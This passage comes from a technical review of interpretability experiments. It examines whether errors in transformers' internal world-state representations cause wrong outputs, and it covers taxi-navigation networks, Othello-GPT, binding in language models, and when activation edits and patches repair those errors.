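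Give-ups are a partial exception. In these rides, the activation as a whole is unusually large and the position is noisy. On 32 such rides, suppressing the stopping signal made the network less likely to stop but barely changed the probability of an illegal move. Beckmann and colleagues then limited the size of the activation outside the dimensions for position and stopping. This lowered the probability of an illegal move by 15.2 percentage points more than random edits did, although the position stayed as noisy as expected from other failures. So something in the activation besides the position error also interferes with the moves, and repairing either one can help.

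### Restoring the position throughout a ride

The edits so far act on one moment of a ride. In their last experiment, Beckmann and colleagues supported the position from beginning to end. After each move they calculated the taxi's true intersection $T$ and added its vector once at layer 11,

$$h \leftarrow h + u_T$$

until the ride ended or the network made an illegal move. They repeated the tests in which the network had done badly.

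| Test | Unedited | With the true position added | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on the streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that end at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The last column follows from the other two. For example, 8.5% of rides left the streets, and the edit lowered that by 5.8 percentage points, so the reduction is $5.8/8.5 \approx 0.68$. The edit applies to every ride, so these figures already account for any rides it spoiled. It also changes which moves the network makes along the way, so the edited rides are not the same failing runs with their errors removed. The researchers compared their layer-18 repairs with random edits of the same size, but they report no such comparison for this edit. Random edits achieved little elsewhere, so they seem unlikely to have greatly reduced illegal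 rides here, but the 68% is less secure without that comparison.

About a third of the illegal rides remain after the edit. Some of them would be unlucky draws, which correcting the position is unlikely to prevent because the network already gave illegal moves almost no probability. Others may be give-ups. The edit also strengthens the true position without removing the wrong ones, so heavy noise could still outweigh it. The remaining third therefore doesn't measure how many rides are readout failures.

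The smaller improvement on detours has at least two possible explanations. In the separate set of detour rides mentioned earlier, 25.6% ended in an illegal move and another 10.7% stopped somewhere other than the destination. If restoring the position prevented 68% of the illegal endings, and all of those rides then reached their destinations, success would rise by about 17 points, but it rose by 8.8. The edit may prevent a smaller share of illegal moves on detours, where the position is already in a worse state. Full corruptions make up 49.0% of the classified detour failures, compared with 28.7% in the original test. Some rides may also avoid an illegal move but later stop in the wrong place.

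Restoring the position probably prevents few wrong stops. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction at layer 20 that indicates arrival at the destination. In ordinary long-distance rides, it was active at 93% of successful stops, but at only 13% of the final states of rides that stopped elsewhere or ran out of moves. Most of these failures therefore don't come from mistaking the current intersection for the destination.

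The compression result is the most relevant to the claim that the model's map is incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, including those that failed, the network placed the taxi at the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures came from later moves. The test draws 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if even one move in any of them, however far along, has a probability below 1% after the other route.

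To test the effect of distance to the destination, the researchers kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 for destinations up to 4 moves away and 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away. Longer continuations give the network more chances to fail, but they can't account for all of the decline. Between destinations 12 to 20 moves away and those more than 60 away, the typical continuation grew from 62 moves to 85, while illegal moves rose from 0.11 to 9.18 per thousand. If the network's representation of the starting intersection were incoherent, the score should have been low for nearby destinations too.

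These results are consistent with what Vafa and colleagues measured. By their definition, a network has recovered the world only if it allows exactly the sequences of moves that the real streets allow, and this one doesn't. But the repairs change the explanation for that failure. Most of the illegal rides seem to come from an unreliable internal estimate of position, and correcting that estimate makes the network behave much more as though its map were accurate.

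### Does the repair supply the legal moves?

The position vectors also encode which moves are legal, which suggests another possible explanation for the repairs. Applying the network's final step to the average layer 31 activation for an intersection recovers the complete set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. Linear probes can read the legal moves from the vectors as early as layer 18. Adding the vector for the true position might therefore raise the scores of the legal moves directly, without the later layers using the taxi's location.

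The position swap is hard to explain this way. Intersections in this graph have about two exits on average, so a network that received only the legal moves at $T$ and chose among them at random would find the destination about half the time. The actual success rate was 93.0%, and picking the right exit that often requires relating the new position to the destination.

A further experiment shows that the vectors encode a location that the network can update. Beckmann and colleagues wrote an intersection's vector into a neutral prompt, gave the network a move, and measured which other position's activity rose the most. For 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested, it was the correct next intersection, out of 4,516 candidates. Vectors that encoded only the list of legal moves could not produce this result, because hundreds of intersections can share the same list but lead to different places.

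Removing noise is also less open to the objection than adding a position, because it adds no information about the true intersection. But it could still remove support for the wrong answer, since the vectors for wrong intersections also encode which moves are legal there.

These results make it very likely that the network uses the vectors as locations, but they don't show which part of the vector prevents an illegal turn. One way to find out would be to write in a different intersection with the same legal moves as the true one. If that prevented the next illegal turn just as well, the information about legal moves would be doing the immediate work, and the benefit should fade over the following moves as the false location led the network astray. The early layer still counts for something. At layer 11 of 48, the move scores are far from final, and an error there that the experimenter can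 correct is an error in the network's internal state, whether one describes it as the wrong corner or as the wrong set of open streets. (General checks for edits that supply the answer come in a later section.)

### Other networks trained on the same streets

If wrong positions cause most illegal turns, networks that misplace the taxi less often should also make fewer illegal turns. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained two smaller networks that allow this comparison. Both have 48 layers but a width of only 384, and both trained on the random walks six times instead of once. One learned only to predict the next move. The other also learned to predict its own next final-layer activation from the current one and the next move, which encourages a network to keep a compact summary of the situation. Beckmann and colleagues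 ran their measurements on these two networks and the larger one.

| Network | Moves with the taxi misplaced | Readings corrected within five moves | Rides that stay on the streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, width 1,600 | 1.52% | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Smaller, next move only | 0.56% | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Smaller, with activation prediction | 0.24% | 77.4% | 97.3% |

The order is as expected, and the small networks without any edit do about as well as the original network with its position restored. But they also trained for much longer, which could have improved their tracking and everything else. The last two rows fit the account less well, because misplaced positions fall by more than half while illegal rides fall only from 3.3% to 2.7%. The second small network recovers from its mistakes less often, which may be part of the reason, and some of its remaining errors may be unrelated to position.

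The maps that Teoh and colleagues reconstructed from their networks' routes are consistent with this. With activation prediction, the false streets were sparse and mostly local. Yet the original network encodes individual intersections almost as well, with 99.6% of them readable at least nine times out of ten, compared with 99.9% for the network with activation prediction. A modest difference in how reliably a network tracks its position can therefore make its reconstructed map look far worse.

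The case for a coherent map does not extend to two other networks that Vafa and colleagues trained, which learned from rides that took the shortest or nearly the shortest path. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections could be read that reliably in these networks, and position swaps succeeded in 26.8% and 31.5% of scenes. The street probes also did poorly, but they were unlikely to succeed because even the current position was hard to read. These networks may lack a coherent map, or they may encode one in a way that average activations don't capture. Either way, an experimenter has no reliable position vector to write into their failing rides, so the repair that worked on the random-walk network cannot yet show why those rides fail.

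## Repairing entity and binding errors in language models

The Manhattan network only has to track its taxi's position. A language model reading ordinary text has to track many things, in particular which facts belong to which person or object. Researchers call this *binding*. A prompt that tests binding might list "baker: paint, pilot: sweep, nurse: count" and end with "The task for pilot is:". The world state is the list of pairs, and the relevant fact is that the pilot sweeps. If the model answers "count", the cause may be a state error about the pilot or a readout failure. In *entity tracking*, the facts also change along the way, for example when the pilot and the nurse swap jobs before the question.

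Small and medium-sized language models fail at such prompts often, so experimenters have plenty of natural errors to repair.

### Correct pairings behind wrong answers

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 public models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In their prompts, 64 random tokens separate the eight pairs from the question. The obligations come from a pool of 25 action words, and an answer counts as correct if the right word has the highest logit in that pool. A linear probe reads the correct obligation from the activation at the last token of the question. They split the 600 prompts in each run equally between training the probe, choosing its layer and testing it.

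When the models answered incorrectly, the probe was right 32.1% of the time on average. Guessing among the eight obligations in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time, so the probe beat guessing by 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). Two models made too few errors to measure, and the probe beat guessing on 12 of the other 14. Its accuracy varied widely between models. It was right on 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors but only 8% of Pythia-410M's, which is worse than guessing. The probe also tended to be more accurate on the errors of models that did better at the task.

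The probe could have scored above the baseline by picking whichever obligation stood out, such as the last one in the list. To check this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn, so that a probe that ignored the question would be right once in eight. The probe's reading changed with the question, and its accuracy was on average 0.371 above the baseline.

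On some failing runs, then, the activation contained the right obligation for the right noun. A missing pairing cannot explain those errors, so they count as readout failures. They are good evidence that not every output error is caused by a state error.

A rough calculation suggests how common they are. Suppose that on each failing run the probe either reads the pairing or guesses among the eight obligations. If it can read a share $q$ of the runs, then

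$$q + \frac{1-q}{8} = 0.321$$

which gives $q \approx 0.22$. By this estimate, a little over a fifth of the errors in an average model are readout failures, and about 60% of those in OPT-1.3B. The remaining errors may be state errors, or the model may have encoded the pairing in a form that the probe cannot read.

The same calculation shows why the average does not classify individual runs. The probe is right on 32% of failing runs, but lucky guesses would account for about 10 of those percentage points, so labelling all of these runs readout failures would be wrong nearly a third of the time. In practice, disagreement between the probe and the model also indicates errors only moderately well. It detected errors better than the model's confidence did, but its advantage over predictive entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was too small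 to distinguish from zero.

### Steering towards the decoded answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues then used the probe's reading to repair the output. They applied the steering edit described earlier in one layer, at the last token of the question, adding a vector half as long as the activation. The vector pointed from the average activation for the obligation the model gave towards the average for the one the probe decoded. If the two obligations are the same, the edit does nothing. The procedure never uses the correct answer, so it could in principle run on prompts whose answer is unknown. These experiments used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler, so the accuracies are not comparable with those above.

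The table gives results for eight models. Its three middle columns show the share of errors repaired when the edit points towards the probe's reading, in a random direction, or towards the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Probe's reading | Random | Correct answer | Correct outputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% → 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% → 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
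| OLMo-2-7B | 49% → 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% → 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% → 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% → 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% → 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% → 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points (interval 6.6 to 28.0). Random edits of the same size repaired far fewer errors, so the direction of the edit matters. The last column shows the correct outputs lost to the probe-guided edit, and these losses sometimes matter as much as the repairs. In Qwen2.5-14B, the edit fixed half of the errors, but the model makes so few errors that losing 6% of its correct outputs cancelled nearly all of the gain.

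The edit towards the correct answer helps to explain why some repairs fail. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it fixed 94% of the errors, so the edit itself works well there, and the low repair rate of 31% comes mostly from the probe's mistakes. In DeepSeek-Coder even the correct answer fixed only 18%. A better probe would barely help at that layer. (This edit spoiled no correct outputs in any model, but only because it has nothing to change when the model has already given the correct answer.)

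A second implementation of the experiment, with four pairs and no filler, gave weaker results. On four Pythia models, the probe-guided edit repaired between 24.5% and 59.3% of errors. On four smaller models from other families, it repaired at most 18.9%, while the edit towards the correct answer repaired at most 37.8%. This implementation used the same layer and edit strength for every model instead of tuning them. Across all eight models, the probe still identified the right pairing on 47% to 80% of errors, against a baseline of 25%. The evidence that the probe can often read the right pairing when the model answers wrongly is therefore stronger than the evidence that this edit can fix the errors.

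### Why can a repair work if the state was already right?

When later layers misuse a state that is already correct (a readout failure), writing in the correct state should not help. But the probe-guided edit can rarely succeed unless the probe has read the right pairing, so most of its successes were on runs that look like readout failures.

The activation may have contained more than one obligation for the same noun. A probe trained on correct answers could pick out "sweep" even if "count" was also there and had more influence on the output. Subtracting the average for "count" and adding the one for "sweep" would then give "sweep" more influence than "count". The silent slips in the Manhattan network were similar. The true position was the strongest one, but weaker false positions still seemed to affect the move. Ravulapalli and colleagues also report that the output was no less sensitive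 to the binding direction on wrong trials than on right ones. The later layers apparently could still respond to the pairing on wrong trials, which fits competition between obligations better than a broken connection. This could be called either a readout failure or a partly wrong state, depending on how those terms are defined.

The edit may also have supplied the answer. In Othello, a repair changes the colour of a disc in the network's internal board state, and the network still has to work out a legal move. Here the obligation for the queried noun is the answer, and the edit is made at the last token of the question, often late in the network (layer 30 of 32 in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct). Its success shows that steering the model towards a particular word can change the output, but not how the model made the original error.

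Putting the probe's reading into the prompt avoids editing activations. Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the decoded pair just before the question for six models, and accuracy rose by 20.5 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-Coder's improvement from 28% to 69% is hard to explain, because the probe in their main experiment, on the same kind of prompt, decoded the right obligation on only 14% of that model's errors. Repeating a wrong pair lowered accuracy in every run of the control. Either the probe was much more accurate in the prompting experiment or something else about the repeated line helped. They did not keep the records of individual trials that would show which explanation is right.

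### How the errors change during training

The balance between missing and unused pairings seems to shift as a model learns. Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the repair on saved versions of Pythia-1.4B from different stages of training, taking the directions from the probe's weights.

| Training steps | Errors | Repaired by correct answer | By probe's reading | By random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
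| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

After 1,000 training steps, no edit worked. After 8,000 steps, an edit towards the correct answer repaired 80% of errors, but one towards the probe's reading repaired only 19%. In a separate set of prompts at that stage, the probe was right on 74 of 321 errors, or 23%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six obligations. The later layers could turn a pairing into an answer, but on most failing runs the probe could find no pairing, so many of these errors look like state errors. By the end of training, the probe was right on 225 of 272 errors, and editing towards its reading repaired most of them.

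This comparison is limited because Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the layer separately at each stage, and the probe may suit the older versions of the model better. The pattern is also less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where editing with the correct answer repaired only 98 of 214 errors after 8,000 steps. Still, the results suggest that the same wrong answer on the same task can have different causes in two versions of one model. They also show that relying on a poor probe can lower accuracy. After 8,000 steps, applying the probe-guided edit to every prompt lowered the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B from 25.5% to 23.8%.

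### When the facts change

The evidence for readout failures comes almost entirely from pairs that stay fixed. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested prompts in which a later instruction overwrites a pairing, and prompts in which a pairing holds only within a stated part of the text. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe was right on 30.7% and 28.4% of errors respectively, which they describe as near the guessing baseline. Explaining the overwriting rule in the prompt did not improve the model's accuracy, which was 22.1% with the explanation and 24.9% without it. The probe results suggest that when the model failed on these prompts, it usually did not have the correct pairing available to use.

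Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, then a series of changes in which objects are added, removed or moved, and end with a question about what one box contains. If a model updated a record of every box as it read, probes at the end of the prompt should be able to recover every object's location. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of each mentioned object were less than 30% accurate, while probes for whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate, where chance is about 50%. The model seems to gather the relevant information once the question specifies a box, rather than keep a running record of all the boxes.

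This mechanism has a particular weakness with removals. When a prompt describes removing an object from a box, the model appears to mark the object's name with a "remove tag", which makes the object a less likely answer later. The tag doesn't specify a box, but this does no harm in ordinary prompts because each object is in only one place.

To test the tag, Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether an object was absent, present or removed, then deleted from the activation everything those probes could read. If $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's weights, the edit is

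$$h \leftarrow h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i \cdot h)\, q_i$$

On 100 prompts that the model had answered correctly, deleting the tag from the object's name in an early layer often made the removed object reappear in the answer. Deleting it from the box number did not, although the probes decoded the tag more accurately there. An experimenter who chose the token by probe accuracy would have edited the wrong one and might have concluded that the model does not use the tag.

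A tag that doesn't specify a box should cause predictable errors, and Tang and colleagues tested for them with 300 prompts in each of three situations. In the first, the prompt removes a hat from Box 0 when the only hat is in Box 3, then asks about Box 3. In the second, two boxes each contain a pill, and the prompt removes one of the pills. In the third, the prompt removes a peach and later puts it in another box. The researchers then deleted the tag in the runs where the model had wrongly left the object out of its answer.

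| Situation | Model | Object wrongly left out | Object restored by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% |
| Object removed, then put back | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% |

The first two situations provide some of the best evidence for error precedence in a language model. The model encodes that the hat is gone when it is still in Box 3. This false state arises at the word "hat", many tokens before the question, and deleting it there restores the hat to the answer in most cases. The success rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each row. The edit also falls short of a full repair, which would have to attach the removal to the correct box. In the prompt with two pills,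 deleting the removal tag gives the right answer about the box that kept its pill, but it would probably give the wrong answer about the other box.

The third situation is different because the tag was accurate when the model wrote it. The peach really had left its box. The model's mistake was to give the removal too much weight against the later instruction, and deleting an accurate tag is a crude remedy for that. The lower success rate in CodeLlama is what one would expect. (The 50% for Llama rests on only a handful of failures.)

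When a model writes out its reasoning, the text records the state, so an experimenter can repair it without changing the activations. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) covers 767 cases in which a Qwen3 model's first mistake was confusing a new item with one that had already appeared. The researchers kept the reasoning up to that point and let the model continue, either without help or after one corrected step. The correction raised the recovery rate by 22 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model, and most of the benefit came from stating whether the item was new. The reasoning before the mistake was the same in both conditions, so the early state error must have caused many of the wrong final answers.

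### A value that appears only late in the network

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies "procedural hallucinations", its term for a model's wrong answers when the prompt fully determines the right one. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", repeats "banana" twelve more times in filler text, and asks for KEY1. In a second task, the prompt assigns three values to one key in turn and asks for the first.

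They separated errors in which the model produced something other than a candidate word from errors in which it chose the wrong candidate. For the second kind, they trained probes on Qwen2.5-3B to read the correct value. With about 50 candidates, random guessing would be correct about 2% of the time.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model correct | Probe at layer 18 | Probe at final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
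| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues interpret these errors as failures to use a value the model has already computed. The 73.9% is striking, but the other columns weaken that interpretation. The probe could hardly find the value halfway through the network, so the model must have retrieved it in the second half. A correct reading from the final activation may show only that "apple" scored almost as high as the model's answer. State errors may be even more common on the harder prompts, since the probe failed on nearly 88% of them in the last row.

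Karim and colleagues also patched activations from successful runs into failing ones. The two prompts in each pair had the same keys and values, but the successful one had random filler. Replacing the output of some late attention steps moved the model towards the right answer, by up to 36% of the gap in a small Gemma model. Replacing the output of the last MLP step moved it further away, by about 20% of the gap in both Gemma and Qwen. They conclude that late MLPs corrupt the pairing. This is puzzling because if the MLP had caused the error in the failing run, swapping in its output from a successful run should have helped. The attention results suggest that failing runs retrieve the value poorly, but they cover only the last eight layers, so the fault could have begun earlier.

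Repeating the correct pairs every 128 tokens in the filler was much more effective. With 1,024 tokens of filler and two keys, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. Distance and distraction therefore cause these failures. But repetition could help the model either encode the pairs or use them, so the result does not show which step had failed.

### Information in the wrong place

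A model can represent a state correctly at one token but less accurately at another where it needs that state. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a grid and gave four open models the words along a random walk across it, such as "city, wing, lamp". After enough steps, the activations for neighbouring words moved closer together, so their arrangement resembled the grid.

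The models could usually give a valid next word when they continued the walk immediately. They often failed when the walk was in a user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The activations during the walk reflected the grid about equally well in both cases, so the errors look like readout failures.

A harder task suggests that errors may also arise because the state degrades before the model uses it. After the walk, Lepori and colleagues gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4×4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so they could often infer the rule. But when the same words appeared in the examples, their activations reflected the grid less well than during the walk. A probe applied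 only to the walk would find a correct state, making the errors look like readout failures, even though the state was already worse at the tokens where the model had to use it. Lepori and colleagues did not edit activations. Copying the words' activations from the walk into the examples would test whether this degradation causes the errors.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) patched activations in models that read images. The models saw up to eight cards with prices, weights and other details and had to choose a set that met several conditions. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every detail correctly in 90.5% of cases but chose a valid set in only 5.75%. The patching experiment used four cards and made one unsuitable card look attractive, which caused the model to fail on problems it had solved before. Replacing all the prompt's activations with those from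 the original problem restored a valid answer in 96% of cases at the first block of layers, 88% at block 24 and 3% at block 27. Activations from an unrelated problem restored no valid answers at the first block.

We can learn little from this about the cause of the failures. Replacing all the activations at the first block is almost the same as showing the model the original picture. At block 24, the patch transfers the details of the cards together with any choice the model has begun to make. Probes predicted which cards belonged to the solution better than chance, but Dai and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the model had already found it. The price of each card is also only part of the relevant state, which includes the totals and which cards go together.

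### Missed emergencies in medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached a much less encouraging conclusion about repairs in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave language models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug combination. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, yet a linear probe on its activations scored a random hazardous case higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time.

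They tried several edits on this model and on Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts.

| Model and edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features from a sparse autoencoder raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
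| Qwen: "detected" direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: "detected" direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The "detected" direction is the average activation for hazards that Qwen flagged minus the average for those it missed. At strength 10, it corrected 24% of the missed hazards. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction corrected three cases and made nine correct ones wrong, so the improvement is probably real. They conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards and that current methods cannot reliably turn it into correct answers.

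The second half of that conclusion fits the data better than the first. A physician wrote nearly all the hazardous cases (132 of 144), while most of the harmless ones (188 of 256) were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only who wrote the text would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The probe also scored at least 95% at every layer, including the earliest, before the model had done much processing. The probe may have relied heavily on style and individual words. If so, Qwen had a less reliable internal judgement to act on than the 98.2% suggests.

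Some of the missed hazards may not have been errors either. Basu and colleagues scored the free-text replies by searching for keywords, which missed advice phrased in the third person, such as contacting the patient's doctor. A refined scoring method raised the share of hazards detected from 45% to 73%. The difference is about 40 cases, half of the 79 that the edits were supposed to correct. Basu and colleagues point out that the same scoring applies with and without an edit. But an edit cannot repair an answer that was already right, so the reported repair rates are hard to interpret.

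Two of the edits are also weak tests of whether the model's knowledge can correct its output. Basu and colleagues tried five strengths for the hazard concepts in Steerling, and setting them to zero was the most successful, but this removes information about the hazard, which is the opposite of a repair. Their sparse autoencoder edit changed no verdicts. They suggest that later layers compensated for it, but an edit that was too weak would have had the same result. To guard against this kind of doubt, Ravulapalli and colleagues showed that their editing code worked by adding the answer directly in the last layer, which fixed at least 99% of errors.

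### Comparing the repairs

The experiments differ in so many ways that their success rates should not be read as competing estimates of one quantity.

| | Ravulapalli and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Basu and colleagues (Qwen, best edit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recall a fixed pairing | List the contents of a box after changes | Recognise a medical hazard |
| Answer | One word | Names of objects | Free text, scored by keywords |
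| Place of the edit | Last token of the question | Name of the removed object | Last token, while the model writes its reply |
| Edit | Towards the obligation decoded on that run | Deletes the remove tag | Same direction for every case |
| Errors repaired | 10–67% | 24–74% | 24% |

The choice of direction probably accounts for part of the difference. Ravulapalli and colleagues computed a new target for each run, so the edit specified which obligation to move towards. Basu and colleagues pushed every case in the same direction, towards the hazards that Qwen tended to flag. That direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the one separating hazardous from harmless cases, so the edit did not clearly encode "this case is hazardous". How much of the output the edit had to change also matters. A push towards "sweep" only had to change the next word, whereas the medical edit had to change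 the advice in a reply of up to 300 tokens.

These results do not support a general rule about whether readable information can correct a language model's errors. A probe's accuracy in reading the state is a poor guide to where an edit will work, as the box numbers showed. Editing towards the *correct* answer is more informative, because it helps distinguish an incorrect probe reading from an ineffective edit. That test could also make the medical result easier to interpret. Qwen could give a one-word verdict on each message, "urgent" or "routine", and the experimenter could compare edits towards the correct verdict, towards the probe's verdict and in a random direction. If the first two repaired most of the errors, Qwen would resemble the models that had the right pairing but did not use it. If even edits towards the correct verdict had little effect, the edit would be at fault, and the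 test would not show what Qwen did with its information.

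## Choosing the layer, position and duration of an edit

Experimenters have repaired internal states with edits ranging from a change to a single activation to changes at every move of a taxi ride. The choice of where and how long to edit matters because a network can undo an edit before it affects the output. If a repair leaves the output unchanged, experimenters can't tell from the output alone whether the network undid the repair or the state never mattered.

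### How a network can undo an edit

Suppose Othello-GPT has encoded the black disc on D5 as white since move 20, and this error causes it to rank an illegal move first after move 24. An experimenter writes "D5 is black" into $h_{5,24}$, the residual stream at the latest position as it enters layer 5. The activations at positions 20 to 23 still encode a white disc, so attention from layer 5 onwards may copy the wrong colour back into position 24.

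Even if the edit corrects the next move, its effect may not last. At position 25, layers 1 to 4 read position 24's unedited activations, and only layers 5 to 8 read the edited ones. Programs that run transformers usually store earlier activations, so the old values remain available for the rest of the game.

When a network generates its own input, a repair has to come before the network outputs an illegal move. Once output, the move stays in the sequence, and correcting the network's representation of D5 afterwards does not remove it.

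Editing several sequence positions helps only if the experimenter writes the correct board state for each one. D5 was white before black captured it, so writing "black" into positions before the capture would add an error. Othello-GPT also encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", so the same black disc needs the "mine" vector at positions where black is about to move and the "yours" vector where white is about to move.

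The table shows what edits of different widths can prove, assuming that they write in the state and not the answer.

| Edit | If the output becomes correct | If the output stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token | Later layers use the state encoded there | The network may have restored the old state or used another copy |
| Several layers, one token | The output depends on the state at that token, somewhere in those layers | Other tokens may still supply the old state |
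| One layer, every token that carries the state | The output depends on the state as encoded at that depth | Other tokens may already have read the old state in lower layers |
| All layers, every token that carries the state | The output depends on what those tokens say | The fault probably lies elsewhere |
| Every step of a long run | Better tracking improves behaviour | The edit may be too weak, or the errors may have other causes |

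Wider edits leave the network fewer ways to restore the old state, but when they succeed, it is harder to tell where the computation went wrong. Continuous edits, such as restoring the taxi's position after every move, also change the rest of the run, so they cannot show what caused a particular error.

### Othello-GPT restores an edited disc

Li and colleagues expected edits to a single layer to fail because later layers take in board information from earlier moves. In a supporting example in their appendix, they flipped the disc on C4 in layer 5, but by the next layer the probe showed its original colour again. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the disc no longer changed back. They illustrate this with one game and do not report how often it happens.

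Single-layer edits can still succeed. In Karvonen's 8-layer chess network, editing only the best middle layer worked almost as well as the full edit. Researchers therefore need to measure, in each case, how well a network can restore a state.

Othello-GPT may restore a disc through its attention heads. Hazineh and colleagues found that some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. These heads appear to copy each square's colour from earlier positions. The result resembles an average of the square's colours over roughly the last ten moves, with more weight on recent moves and the most on moves that flipped the disc. In one game, the network encoded the disc on D3 as white at move 18, although black had captured it at move 16. At move 19, attention in an early layer changed the encoding to black, probably by drawing on move 16.

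This only roughly describes what the attention layers do, but it would explain the C4 example. An edit at the latest position changes one colour in the average and leaves the others unchanged. An edit that also marked the disc as just flipped might last longer, because later positions would give it more weight.

The same averaging can correct the network's own mistakes, as it probably did with D3. Repairing a mistake that the network has already corrected would not change the output, even in a network whose output always follows its internal board.

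### One layer or all layers in a grid world

In a language model that navigates a grid, edits always worked when applied to all layers but had no effect when applied to a single layer. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map showing walls, a goal and its own position. The model wrote brief reasoning and then chose one step.

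The researchers' probes gave some reason to suspect state errors. On average, 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true map were optimal on the map the probes decoded from the activations. But the probes got only about 70% of the cells right, and a bad move can be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, so the researchers also tried patching.

Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of either the model or the goal. The grids in each pair had no optimal move in common, and the model chose an optimal move on both. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other at four sites: the whole grid, the changed cells, and the tokens just before and just after the reasoning. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone changed none of 456 actions. Patching all layers at once always changed the action, though the main text limits this result to patches at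 the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. The action did not change in the 144 control runs where it should have stayed the same.

They conclude that no single tested layer holds the information that determines the action. The result of 0 out of 456 is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Layer 23 is the last layer of GPT-OSS-20B, which has 24 layers numbered from 0. If the patch replaced that layer's output at the grid tokens, no later layer could have passed the change on to the action. For patches at layers 7 and 15, attention in the lower layers had already carried information about the old grid to later tokens. Any reasoning the model had already written about the old grid would also have stayed in the input.

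The all-layer result is also weak evidence about the model's internal map. Like the patches in the card-selection experiment, the all-layer patch may be equivalent to swapping the input or copying a finished choice. Patching a range of layers, such as 7 to 15, at the grid tokens would be more informative because it would block some of the restoration without replacing the whole input.

### The right token depends on the layer

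In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models give correct answers to damaged inputs, such as questions with misspelt or replaced words. They patched activations at selected tokens from runs on the undamaged input into runs on the damaged one, then measured the change in the correct answer's logit.

In a 10-layer network trained on number sequences, patches in the first layer had about 20 times more effect at damaged tokens than at intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, patches at intact tokens had the larger effect. In the late layers, nearly all the effect came from patches at the last token, where the network makes its prediction. Pretrained language models showed the same shift, but its depth varied with the task.

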